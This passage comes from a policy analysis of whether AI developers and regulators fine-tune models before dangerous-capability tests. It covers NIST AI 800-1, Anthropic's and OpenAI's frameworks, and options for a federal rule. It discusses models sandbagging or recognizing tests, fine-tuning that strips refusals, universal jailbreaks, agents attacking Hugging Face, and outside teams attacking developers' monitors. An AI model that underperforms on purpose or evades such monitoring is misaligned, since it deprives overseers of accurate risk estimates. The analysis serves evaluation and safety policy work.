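Now suppose the evaluator has only the prompted score, because the developer provides no way to train the model. Under AI 800-1's advice on unequal effort, the evaluator should allow for what a better-equipped threat actor could add. The evaluator can start by subtracting the upper limit of the prompted interval, 28%, from the danger level, 40%, which leaves 12 percentage points. The evaluator can then report that the test rules out the danger level only if all the methods it left out would together add less than about 12 points.

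Readers can check such a statement against their own view of the threat. It also separates two kinds of uncertainty. The interval from 12% to 28% covers chance in the choice of tasks, while the 12-point margin has to allow for fine-tuning, better tools and anything else missing from the test.

The evaluator might narrow the gap without training the model. In its advice on red-teaming safeguards, NIST suggests making up for a team's limited resources with extra access or by splitting a complex task into parts. The same idea could help in a capability test. If a model fails to plan a whole laboratory procedure but completes every step when the evaluator sets them one at a time, fine-tuning may need to add only the planning. The evaluator should report the easier version separately, because its score can't be compared with the danger level for the full task.

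The next step is to estimate how much fine-tuning would have raised the score. The best evidence would come from fine-tuning a similar open-weight model on the same kind of task and measuring its gain on the same test. Published results are weaker evidence because they come from other models and tests. The table shows how much the conclusion depends on which published result the evaluator uses.

| Basis for the estimate | Allowance for fine-tuning | Prompted upper limit plus allowance | Below 40%? |
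|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss on professional-level hacking exercises | About 0 points | 28% | Yes |
| Baobab on science questions | 10 points | 38% | Yes, narrowly |
| A similar model that gained 12 points on the same test (invented) | 12 points | About 40% | Too close to say |
| Oak on hacking challenges | 35 points | 63% | No |

A gain in percentage points on one test also doesn't imply the same gain on another. Baobab started at about 50% on the science questions, so a 10-point gain raised its odds of a correct answer by half. The same change in odds would take a model from 20% to only about 27%. Oak had been trained to underperform, so its gain is a poor estimate for a model that shows no sign of sandbagging. But an evaluator who suspects a model of sandbagging has no good reason to prefer the smaller figures.

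An allowance based on fine-tuning results covers only the kind of training that produced them. NIST's margin of safety is meant to be broader. NIST's glossary gives the example of threat actors with more time, resources and knowledge than the model's testers. The glossary also defines the margin in terms of risk, so expressing it in test points is a simplification that works only as well as the test score tracks the danger.

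NIST gives no number or formula for the size of the margin, and better statistics could not provide one. Part of the margin covers untried methods, so no experiment can measure their effect directly. The rest depends on how an organization weighs the risk of passing a dangerous model against the risk of holding back a harmless one. With a margin of 5 points, the model in the example passes easily, but fine-tuning could then take it over the danger level. With a margin of 35 points, a model passes only if its upper limit is below 5%, which would hold back many harmless models. A developer might reasonably use the smaller margin for a nuisance such as spam and the larger one for help with a biological weapon.

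The evaluator can still let others challenge the judgement. It should set the margin before seeing the score, cite the evidence for it, and say which threat actors it is meant to cover. If the model does not pass, NIST suggests considering more safeguards, a more limited release, or more time to get a reliable estimate. If no fine-tuning test has been done, the developer could use that time to run one or let the evaluator run it.

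## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind commit to and do

Developers hold the weights of their own models, so they can run fine-tuning tests that outside evaluators often cannot. Anthropic's current safety policy does not mention fine-tuning or commit the company to any particular elicitation method. OpenAI used both kinds of fine-tuning on gpt-oss, and in August 2026 it announced it would revise its framework.

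The comparison does not cover Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Google's tests of its open-weight Gemma models, or the system cards for the three companies' newest models. A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks when releasing it.

### Anthropic's policy since July 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic calls it a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company rewrote the policy in February and revised it four times by July, so readers may need to check for a newer version before citing it.

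Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. For each model covered, the report must document the capability evaluations and their results, and explain how the model's capabilities, the possible threats and the safeguards relate to one another. Anthropic comes closest to setting a standard for the evaluations when it promises to "put significant effort into investigating" the case for risk. The word "elicitation" appears only in the record of past changes.

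A Risk Report could therefore satisfy the policy whether it was based on prompts alone or on months of specialist training. AI 800-1 is only a draft, but it is more specific because NIST sets a target of maximum performance and names three methods.

Anthropic says AI is developing too quickly for it to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold, so it asks developers to make a strong argument for safety instead. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would like outside bodies to judge the arguments. Until such bodies exist, Anthropic mostly decides for itself whether it has done enough elicitation.

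### Which threats would call for fine-tuning

The policy has four capability thresholds. Anthropic does not match them to elicitation methods, so the last column of the table is an inference from the threats Anthropic describes.

| Threshold | Threat | Most relevant elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | A helpful-only model, or refusal-removing fine-tuning |
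| Help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapon | A well-funded team with recent PhD graduates | Capability fine-tuning, if the team could obtain the weights |
| Sabotage by a misaligned model | A model that works against the people relying on it | Training on the tested tasks, in case the model hides its ability |
| Automated research | Models that could replace Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress | Any training that Anthropic's own staff could do |

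For known weapons, Anthropic has given a reason to worry more about a model losing its refusals than about it gaining skill. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, it said the main danger was that many users would get access to a model without working safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests, than through theft. A helpful-only model is a good approximation of the model those users would have.

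Anthropic's threshold for new weapons involves a stronger actor, for example a program with millions of dollars, which resembles the attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss. A model meets the threshold if such a team could, "using the model", do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic does not say whether "the model" includes a version that the team has trained further.

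At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that every leading developer show that well-resourced groups are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through "stolen or modified model weights". A developer could show that the weights are unlikely to be stolen, or fine-tune the model and show that it is still unlikely to help such groups cause a catastrophe. Anthropic emphasizes security and suggests protection roughly at SL4, a high level on a scale from the research organization RAND. This is one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following.

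Elicitation matters less for part of the automated research threshold. Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed if it saw or expected a doubling in the pace of AI progress, probably because of automated research. Its staff can observe this in their own work, where they already have good reason to train and equip the models well. The threshold would also be crossed if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which is harder to judge without testing what the models could do at their best.

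None of the four thresholds concerns cyberattacks by outsiders. The policy allows Risk Reports to cover other threats, but it gives no basis for assuming that Anthropic fine-tunes its models before cyber tests. In AI 800-1, by contrast, NIST discusses elicitation in the most detail in the cyber appendix.

### From a fixed budget to a general promise

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was more specific. According to the record of changes, the policy's testing method included using 1% of compute for elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer between the tested model and a danger threshold. Anthropic dropped both figures in October 2024.

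The 1% rule gave outsiders something to check, but it tied the effort to the size of the model instead of the threat. Suppose it meant 1% of the computation used to train the model. For gpt-oss-120b, that would be 21,000 chip-hours, or $42,000 at the $2 hourly price assumed earlier. OpenAI's imagined attacker had at least $1 million. If training a model cost $C$ and a threat actor could spend $B$ on fine-tuning it, a 1% budget would match the actor's only when:

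$$0.01C \geq B \quad\text{or}\quad C \geq 100B$$

The rule would have matched a $1 million attacker only if the original training had cost $100 million. It would have required too little for smaller models and more than necessary for the largest ones.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the figures with a requirement to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries". This was less specific but better targeted, and close to what NIST recommended three months later. An evaluator who expected an adversary to fine-tune the model would have had to do the same or explain why the test was still adequate. Anthropic also required informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change a model's performance on the same tasks. That research would include better fine-tuning methods, so the policy made some allowance for what others might do later.

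Anthropic said it made the change because specific methods go out of date and the science of evaluation was too immature to set a precise buffer. Both reasons are fair, but they do not explain why Anthropic also dropped the later rule about adversaries' efforts, which named no method and would not have become outdated.

The change in the policy's overall design may explain it better. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, Anthropic could deploy a model with standard safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A test that missed a capability could therefore leave a dangerous model underprotected. Under version 3.4, Anthropic promises to maintain strong protections against weapons misuse and to assess the risk that remains. Underestimating a model's skill does less harm if those protections are already in place,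 unless the model is stolen.

Anthropic has also changed its rules on when to test again. In 2024, it required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with gains in efficiency) or after six months of improvements made following a model's main training. Such improvements would normally include fine-tuning. The current policy requires regular Risk Reports, with extra analyses mainly when Anthropic deploys a significantly more capable model. If outsiders found a better way to draw biological skills out of an existing model, Anthropic would not have to publish a new analysis until the next scheduled report.

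### What Anthropic has reported about its tests

Anthropic's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 review that found some of the company's evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, including best-of-N, in which evaluators generate several answers and keep the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which they ask the model to reason step by step. Anthropic believed the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low, and said it had begun tracking such gaps systematically.

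The review gives no measurements to support that belief, but it shows how a deadline can affect elicitation. Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days late because its teams wanted more time to improve their methods. It then extended the interval between assessments from three months to six, to avoid "rushed elicitation". Capability fine-tuning takes longer than rewriting prompts, so a longer interval makes it easier to include.

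Anthropic has fine-tuned a model for at least one capability test, the test of Claude 3 that Greenblatt and colleagues criticized. It also made a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared it with the US AI Safety Institute. Both cases are too old to show what Anthropic does with its current models.

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage so that it would not rely on those judgements alone. This is a sensible response to an uncertain test, but it replaces an argument about capability with one about risk and does not narrow the elicitation gap.

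Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) takes a similar approach to misaligned models. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, then makes claims about their intentions and the measures that would limit any harm. Anthropic acknowledges that the models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognize evaluations more often, than it believes. A model that recognizes a test could sandbag on it. Training the model on the tested tasks, as in the British auditing game, would be a useful check.

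### Who could object to missing fine-tuning

Anthropic's policy gives several groups a chance to notice poor elicitation. Anthropic staff look for weaknesses in the methods while drafting a Risk Report, and at least 200 employees receive the final, unredacted version. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate.

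Outside experts may also review a report. Anthropic wants reviewers who understand how evaluations can mislead, and it asks them to comment publicly on the quality of the reasoning. A reviewer could object if Anthropic had tested a model only with prompts. But under the policy, reviewers get the report but not the model, so they might not be able to fine-tune it themselves.

Anthropic must get a full external review only when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and leaves out information that outsiders would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, can ask for a review in other cases. A separate review, about once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's procedures. Those procedures do not include fine-tuning, so the reviewer would have no reason to object if Anthropic did not do it.

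Anthropic can redact details of its training methods from its public reports. Those details might include how it fine-tuned a model for a test, so readers may have trouble telling what it did. The company must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason.

Competition is unlikely to fill the gap. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safety measure if it is much better than Anthropic's own and no more costly to adopt. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss probably would not count as such a measure, because fine-tuning a model for a test measures risk but does not itself reduce it.

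### Is the policy still a commitment?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi called the February rewrite "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He argued that Anthropic can change it at any time, and that its standard, a strong argument, is so flexible that outsiders have to rely on trust. He also repeated another critic's point that a company that does not trust its own capability measurements has a problem with any rule that depends on them.

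Anthropic answers in the policy itself that no single developer can control the overall risk, and that if it paused while less careful companies continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) also said that the changes would make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

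The criticism is too broad when applied to the whole policy, because Anthropic commits to regular Risk Reports and several forms of internal oversight, and must publish any change to the policy by the date it takes effect. But the critic has the better case on elicitation. The argument about competitors explains why a company might refuse to pause alone, but not why it couldn't promise to test its models as thoroughly as a likely attacker would. That promise would burden the company far less than a pause and doesn't depend on what competitors do.

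### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023 and the second version in April 2025. The second version has Tracked Categories of dangerous capability and adds Research Categories for areas that could lead to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. OpenAI says it is investing in its "capability elicitation techniques" in the research areas, but this statement does not commit it to a method.

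The framework's rules on evaluation determine how OpenAI must test the tracked capabilities. The most useful wording would link the testing to the access that outsiders will have, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the second version, credits OpenAI with thinking more clearly about how evaluations and safeguards fit together. OpenAI says the framework explains how it will confirm internally, and show externally, that its safeguards are sufficient. The commentary criticizes the sections on safeguards for generally not stating how certain OpenAI must be of this, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". METR raised a similar problem about capabilities when it asked for the unpublished criteria behind the gpt-oss decision.

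In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers matters such as security, reporting on models and advice from outside experts. OpenAI (2026) said the document explains how the company's practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It also said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the new document did not replace it.

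In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" its framework to bring together its safeguards across training and deployment. It had paused some training after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and after early evidence that a new model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The announcement covers monitoring, alignment and security, but not how OpenAI will measure what a model can do.

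OpenAI published further safeguards on 18 November covering research, internal use and external release, according to the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). It is unclear whether these are the promised revision, so the April 2025 framework is the latest version that can safely be cited.

### What the Astra finding needed

OpenAI ran more evaluations after its first warning in August, and on 1 September it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that this means Astra can, "with the right tools and access", find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on a range of well-defended targets without human guidance.

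OpenAI concluded that the capability was present, so the finding does not depend on whether it fine-tuned Astra. The result does not cover Astra's abilities in biology or other fields. If OpenAI judged the model to be below a danger level in one of those fields, readers would need to know whether it had tested a version without refusals and whether it had trained that version on the subject. A single label for the whole model cannot convey this, so a system card should describe elicitation separately for each field.

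### Fine-tuning a model like Astra safely

OpenAI's new security rules would make the gpt-oss study harder to repeat. By August 2026, OpenAI required its strictest safeguards for work involving Astra or models built for cyber tasks. Code written by a model must run in an isolated environment, and a single security failure must not give the model access to the internet or other internal networks.

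OpenAI also monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to its more capable models. Automated detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems. If these systems find a likely breach of an important security boundary, OpenAI alerts its staff and expects them to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

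This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the work it monitors, although OpenAI says the figure varies widely. A fine-tuning study that spent $500,000 on running a model would therefore need about $100,000 more. OpenAI can afford that, but it could matter to a small outside team, which would also have to build the monitoring system.

Under the November rules, according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI trains models in environments without an internet connection, stops the work automatically if a model gets online, and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. These rules create another difficulty for evaluators, who could not train a model with a live browser as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A stored collection of web pages would be a reasonable substitute and would make it easier to exclude pages with the answers, but it might understate what an attacker could do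 with the whole internet.

These precautions are a good reason to plan fine-tuning tests carefully, but they don't justify skipping the tests for a model whose weights a capable group might steal, since that group would not take the same precautions.

### The companies beside AI 800-1

Comparing how Google DeepMind tests Gemini and Gemma would be especially informative. Gemini is Google's main family of closed models, while anyone can download and fine-tune Gemma. If Google fine-tuned only Gemma before testing, that would suggest it matches elicitation to the access outsiders have. If it fine-tuned neither, the gap between the capabilities its tests elicit and those outsiders could elicit would be larger for Gemma.

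In the table, "not assessed" means that the answer is unknown here, and not that the company does no fine-tuning.

| Framework | Does it name fine-tuning? | Does it commit the organization to fine-tune? | Which kind? | Reported practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1, second draft | Yes | No, it is a voluntary recommendation | Not specified | No published case of CAISI fine-tuning a model before a capability test is known |
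| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | No | No, it promises only "significant effort" | None | Fine-tuned Claude 3 for one test and made a helpful-only Claude 3.5 Sonnet; newest models not assessed |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, second version | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Both kinds for gpt-oss; a helpful-only version of o3; Astra not assessed |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed for Gemini or Gemma |

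## What a federal fine-tuning requirement would need

No known federal rule requires developers to fine-tune a model before testing it for dangerous capabilities. To turn NIST's recommendation into a requirement, the government would need legal authority, access to the models, money for computing, trained staff, and rules for handling the more dangerous models that the tests would produce. CAISI's agreements with developers provide some of the access, but their public terms provide little else that the government would need.

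### Legal authority

In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, proposed requiring developers of dual-use foundation models to report their red-team results to the government. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) asked the bureau to add that these results should be "based on relevant guidance from NIST AI 800-1". Only the July draft of that guidance existed then, but NIST named fine-tuning in the next draft three months later. A binding rule with METR's wording would have pointed developers to that advice.

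Even so, the rule would have required developers to report their tests without specifying which tests to run. METR also listed details that the bureau could request, such as the scaffold and the number of attempts. For studies of how much a model helps people, the list included whether the developer had fine-tuned the model not to refuse harmful requests. Nothing on the list covered fine-tuning to improve a model's capabilities.

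The proposal rested on Executive Order 14110, which had told the Commerce Department to set reporting requirements. President Trump revoked that order, removing the instruction. His June 2026 order rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. A testing requirement could avoid both if developers had to run a test and report the result but remained free to release the model. It would still need a legal basis, and the clearest would be a new act of Congress.

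The Gottheimer–Lawler bill would give the National Security Agency access to certain models for 30 days before release. That would make fine-tuning possible, but the agency could still test with prompts alone unless the law required it to fine-tune the models.

A legal duty would also need more precise wording than NIST's. In its letter on the July draft, SIIA warned that lawmakers had begun to write NIST's guidance into law, citing Colorado's AI law. If a legislature copied the instruction to "maximize" performance, no developer could prove it had complied. A workable rule would specify the kind of fine-tuning, set a minimum training budget and define when the developer could stop.

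### What CAISI's agreements provide

CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that it has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

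| What a requirement would need | What is public about the agreements |
|---|---|
| Legal authority | They are voluntary |
| Access | CAISI can test models before and after release, often with reduced or removed safeguards; no promise of weights or a training service is known |
| Computing budget | No terms are known |
| Staff | Evaluators from across the government can take part; no terms on staffing are known |
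| Handling of trained models | Testing can take place in classified environments; no terms on storing or deleting trained models are known |

News accounts differ on how firmly developers have promised to supply versions of their models with fewer safeguards. JBizNews' *U.S. Government Expands AI Safety Testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* says companies "will" provide them, while Digital Policy Alert says they "may". ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May and that developers "frequently" provide such versions. It is safest to treat supplying them as a common practice rather than an obligation.

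The phrase "reduced or removed safeguards" is also ambiguous. It could mean a helpful-only model, which would spare CAISI the work of removing refusals. It could equally mean a model with its outer filters off but its trained refusals intact, like the US models in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report. Anyone who relies on a CAISI test should ask which version CAISI received.

Neither version lets CAISI do capability fine-tuning. For a closed model, it would need one of three arrangements:

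- The developer gives CAISI a copy of the weights. CAISI can then train the model as it likes, but it must also protect the weights from theft.
- The developer runs the training on data that CAISI supplies. The weights stay where they are, but CAISI reveals its data to the company, which it could not do with classified material about weapons unless the staff involved had clearance.
- CAISI's staff work inside the developer's systems. This avoids moving the weights, but the developer controls the equipment and can see much of what the evaluators do.

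The last arrangement has a partial precedent. METR's *Updates* page reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems in an agreed test, and that a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. Those projects did not involve fine-tuning, but they show that developers will give outsiders weeks of access to sensitive systems. Classified facilities might solve the data problem if a developer agreed to install its model in one.

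### Money, time and staff

The cost of computing varies widely with the model and the threat. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost well under $1,000 at ordinary rental prices, but those models were small. For gpt-oss, OpenAI imagined an attacker with at least $1 million to spend. If CAISI had spent $1 million on each of its first 40 evaluations, the total would have been $40 million, four times its reported annual budget of $10 million.

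CAISI could not afford a test on that scale for every model, so a requirement would have to come with more funding, make developers pay for the tests, or limit the number of models tested. Private evaluators are growing faster than CAISI. In August 2026, METR said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, roughly seven times CAISI's annual budget.

Time could be just as scarce. OpenAI told reviewers of its gpt-oss study that their recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days, and METR alone made 17 recommendations. A 30-day government review contains about 21 business days, which leaves little time to collect training data, run the training, find out why it failed and try again. The government could ease this by asking for a near-final version of the model earlier, then repeating the less demanding tests on the finished one.

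Staff may be the hardest part to supply quickly. Capability fine-tuning requires people who can run reinforcement learning on very large models and specialists who can write and grade problems in biology or cybersecurity. CAISI had a newly appointed director, Chris Fall, when it announced the May agreements, but reportedly had no permanent leader by November. A law that required CAISI to fine-tune models without paying for a team would probably lead to short, weak training runs, and the resulting low scores could make the models seem safer than they are.

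### Custody of the trained model

A fine-tuning requirement would increase the number of models deliberately trained to be good at hacking or biology. The law would need to specify who may hold these models, how long they may keep them, and who is responsible if one leaks. It would also need to cover the training data and the record of which methods worked, since these could help an attacker repeat the training on another model.

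Attackers also target outside evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, they systematically probed its public-facing infrastructure. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either case. The consequences could have been far worse if METR had been storing the weights of a model trained for cyberattacks and the attackers had reached them.

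In its 2024 letter to the Bureau of Industry and Security, METR recommended ordinary protections for the information that developers would report, including encrypted email, strict access controls and defenses against phishing. It also asked the bureau to explain how it might share that information inside and outside the government. Fine-tuning results would need at least the same care.

### What the comment letters asked for

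No commenter on AI 800-1 is known to have asked NIST to require fine-tuning. Most of the comment letters address the July 2024 draft, which did not yet recommend fine-tuning to evaluators.

METR seems to have pushed hardest on elicitation. It says its September 2024 letter on the AI 800-1 draft suggested "expanded guidance on capability elicitation and robust model safeguards". NIST expanded its guidance in January, though not necessarily because of METR's letter. IAPS, a policy research group, asked NIST in its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* to consider a model's "available affordances", such as its scaffold and tools.

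Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), most of them researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, also commented on the July draft. They wanted developers to validate their evaluations, and noted that a high score can overstate the danger, since a model might be capable of a dangerous task while real users "fail to elicit or benefit from those capabilities". This is the opposite of the usual worry about elicitation. They were stricter than most on open models, recommending a more extensive risk assessment before a developer publishes the weights of a highly capable model, and no publication at all if it is more capable than every existing model.

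In writing about the July draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, and the research institute Data & Society warned that fine-tuning can easily undo a model's safeguards, even when the training data is harmless (CDT and Data & Society, 2024). This can happen whether customers fine-tune through an API or on their own copy. The two groups wanted developers to tell companies that adapt their models how fragile the safeguards are, and to offer tools for testing the adapted versions. But they recommended that red teams work under realistic conditions, with the same filters, tools and scaffold that the released product would have. Such tests would show what an ordinary customer could do with the model, but not what someone who stole the weights could do.

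Three other responses to the July draft focus more on openness than on testing methods. SIIA thought NIST's advice to hold back a model until its misuse risk is under control would be "even harder (if not impossible)" for developers of open models to follow. Stanford HAI (2024), Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, supported the draft overall. With colleagues at two other Stanford centers, it wanted open releases to continue unless there was evidence of marginal risk. The AI Alliance announced that it had sent NIST a detailed response, but the announcement contains no position on elicitation.

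The January 2025 draft included a new recommendation on fine-tuning, but two organizations that wrote about the draft seem not to have addressed it. CDT called the draft "a marked improvement" and asked NIST to encourage developers to give independent evaluators access before release, but did not discuss elicitation. Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) summarizes five proposed changes, none of them about elicitation. This silence is weak evidence of consent, because companies have little reason to object to a voluntary recommendation. A binding one would probably attract many more comments.

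### Cost to small developers

A small company could reasonably say that it cannot afford a study like OpenAI's. SIIA wanted NIST to describe practices as "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. Fine-tuning is a good example of such a practice, because NIST recommends it without explaining how to do it.

The definition of a dual-use foundation model would not by itself limit a requirement to a small number of models. Schuett and colleagues estimated in 2024 that at least 180 released models already met its requirements on size and training method, but thought that few, if any, posed serious risks. They proposed lighter duties for models trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ computing operations.

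At that threshold, a fine-tuning study would cost little compared with training the model. An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about $10^{15}$ operations a second in a number format commonly used for training, so $10^{26}$ operations would take at least 28 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, training would cost at least $56 million, and a $1 million fine-tuning study would add less than 2%.

But the threshold would have exempted gpt-oss. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train the larger model, and even at the chip's full speed that gives:

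$$2.1 \times 10^{6} \times 3600 \times 10^{15} \approx 7.6 \times 10^{24}$$

This is about one-thirteenth of the threshold, so a rule based only on training computation would not have covered the model used in the best-documented fine-tuning test of an open-weight release. Schuett and colleagues themselves call computation a "good, but imperfect" proxy for capability. A capability score would be a better trigger, perhaps with an inexpensive screening test for smaller models.

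### Burden on open releases

A requirement that applied only to open-weight models would make releasing weights more expensive, and some developers might respond by keeping theirs private. Stanford HAI's condition is that open releases should continue unless there is evidence of marginal risk, which puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

Fine-tuning tests are one of the few ways to gather that evidence before publication. They can also help an open developer show that its model adds little to what older public models can do. A rule could let CAISI fine-tune the older model once and publish the result, so that developers would not each have to repeat the work.

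The evidence from CDT and Data & Society also suggests that a rule limited to open-weight models would be too narrow. Closed models offered with a fine-tuning service can also lose their safeguards when users fine-tune them.

### Loss of comparability

Stanford HAI reports that Stanford scholars urged NIST to strengthen its guidance on reproducible and third-party evaluations. Mandatory fine-tuning could make both kinds of evaluation harder. Scores from developers who used different data and training methods would not be directly comparable, and if the data were hazardous, developers could not publish enough detail for others to repeat the test.

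A rule could require developers to report two results. For the first, every developer would use the same public training tasks and the same number of training steps, so the scores would be roughly comparable. For the second, which regulators would use to judge danger, each developer would train its model as well as it could within a stated budget. The shared training set would need to be replaced regularly, because developers could include old versions in a model's original training.

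Bad faith and lack of effort are more serious problems than comparability. A developer that wants to release its model benefits from a low score, and if the rule set no standard for fine-tuning, it could comply with 50 steps on poor data. Using independent evaluators, as CDT recommended, would make this harder. Having companies decide what level of risk is unacceptable before they measure it, as the Center for AI Policy proposed, would also make it harder.

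### The White House accord, state laws and the EU's code

The White House accord calls for minimum internal-control standards and an external auditor at each of the six companies, but its reported terms do not include a testing method. If the standards mention elicitation, an auditor could check whether a company had fine-tuned its models. Otherwise the auditor would have nothing specific to check. The accord has no legal force in either case.

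This comparison does not cover the elicitation terms in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, or any in California, New York or Illinois law. The EU's code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. A fine-tuning term in the code would therefore affect American developers that signed it. Anyone drafting a federal rule should check all of these texts first. SIIA asked NIST to work toward consistent approaches across jurisdictions, and meeting two slightly different fine-tuning duties would waste money that developers could spend on one good test.

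### Narrower rules

Congress could limit the duty to open-weight models that score close to a danger level. Let $u$ be the upper end of the confidence interval for the prompted score, $a$ an allowance for what fine-tuning might add, and $T$ the danger level. The developer would have to fine-tune the model before release if:

$$u + a \geq T$$

If the danger level were 40% and the allowance 12 points, a model would have to be fine-tuned when the top of its confidence interval reached 28%. A model that solved 20 of 100 tasks would just trigger this requirement, because its interval reaches about 28%, but a model that solved 10 would not, because its interval reaches only about 16%. The rule would save most developers the expense of fine-tuning.

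The rule would fail for a model that hides its ability. Suppose a model solves 5 of 100 tasks with prompting alone but would solve 40 after training, a gain like Oak's in the British auditing game. The confidence interval for its prompted score reaches only about 9%, so the rule would exempt it even though it can reach the danger level. The government could catch some of these models by fine-tuning a random sample of the exempt ones.

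A duty to explain would be lighter still. Every developer above a certain size would report whether it had removed the model's refusals, whether it had trained the model to improve its skills, and how much data and computing it had used. A developer that skipped either step would explain why and say how much it had allowed for the missing training. This would add a few lines to the kind of report METR proposed in 2024. The government would need legal authority and a few new staff at most, but it would not need the model's weights or a computing budget.

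Companies might meet the requirement by copying the same vague paragraph into every report. CDT warned that vague documentation often fails its purpose, and suggested that developers consult the people who will use the documentation when writing it. It also proposed that platforms such as Hugging Face, where developers publish open models, set norms for documenting misuse risk. A platform could ask for a statement on fine-tuning when a developer uploads new weights, which would not require a new law.

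The duty to explain is the better place to start, because the government could enforce it with its current resources and would learn how often developers already fine-tune. There is also a good case for requiring both kinds of fine-tuning for open-weight models near a danger level. Their developers already have the weights, so access is not an obstacle, and they cannot take the models back after release. CAISI could then repeat the training on some of those models without anyone's permission, but it would be too late to stop the release.
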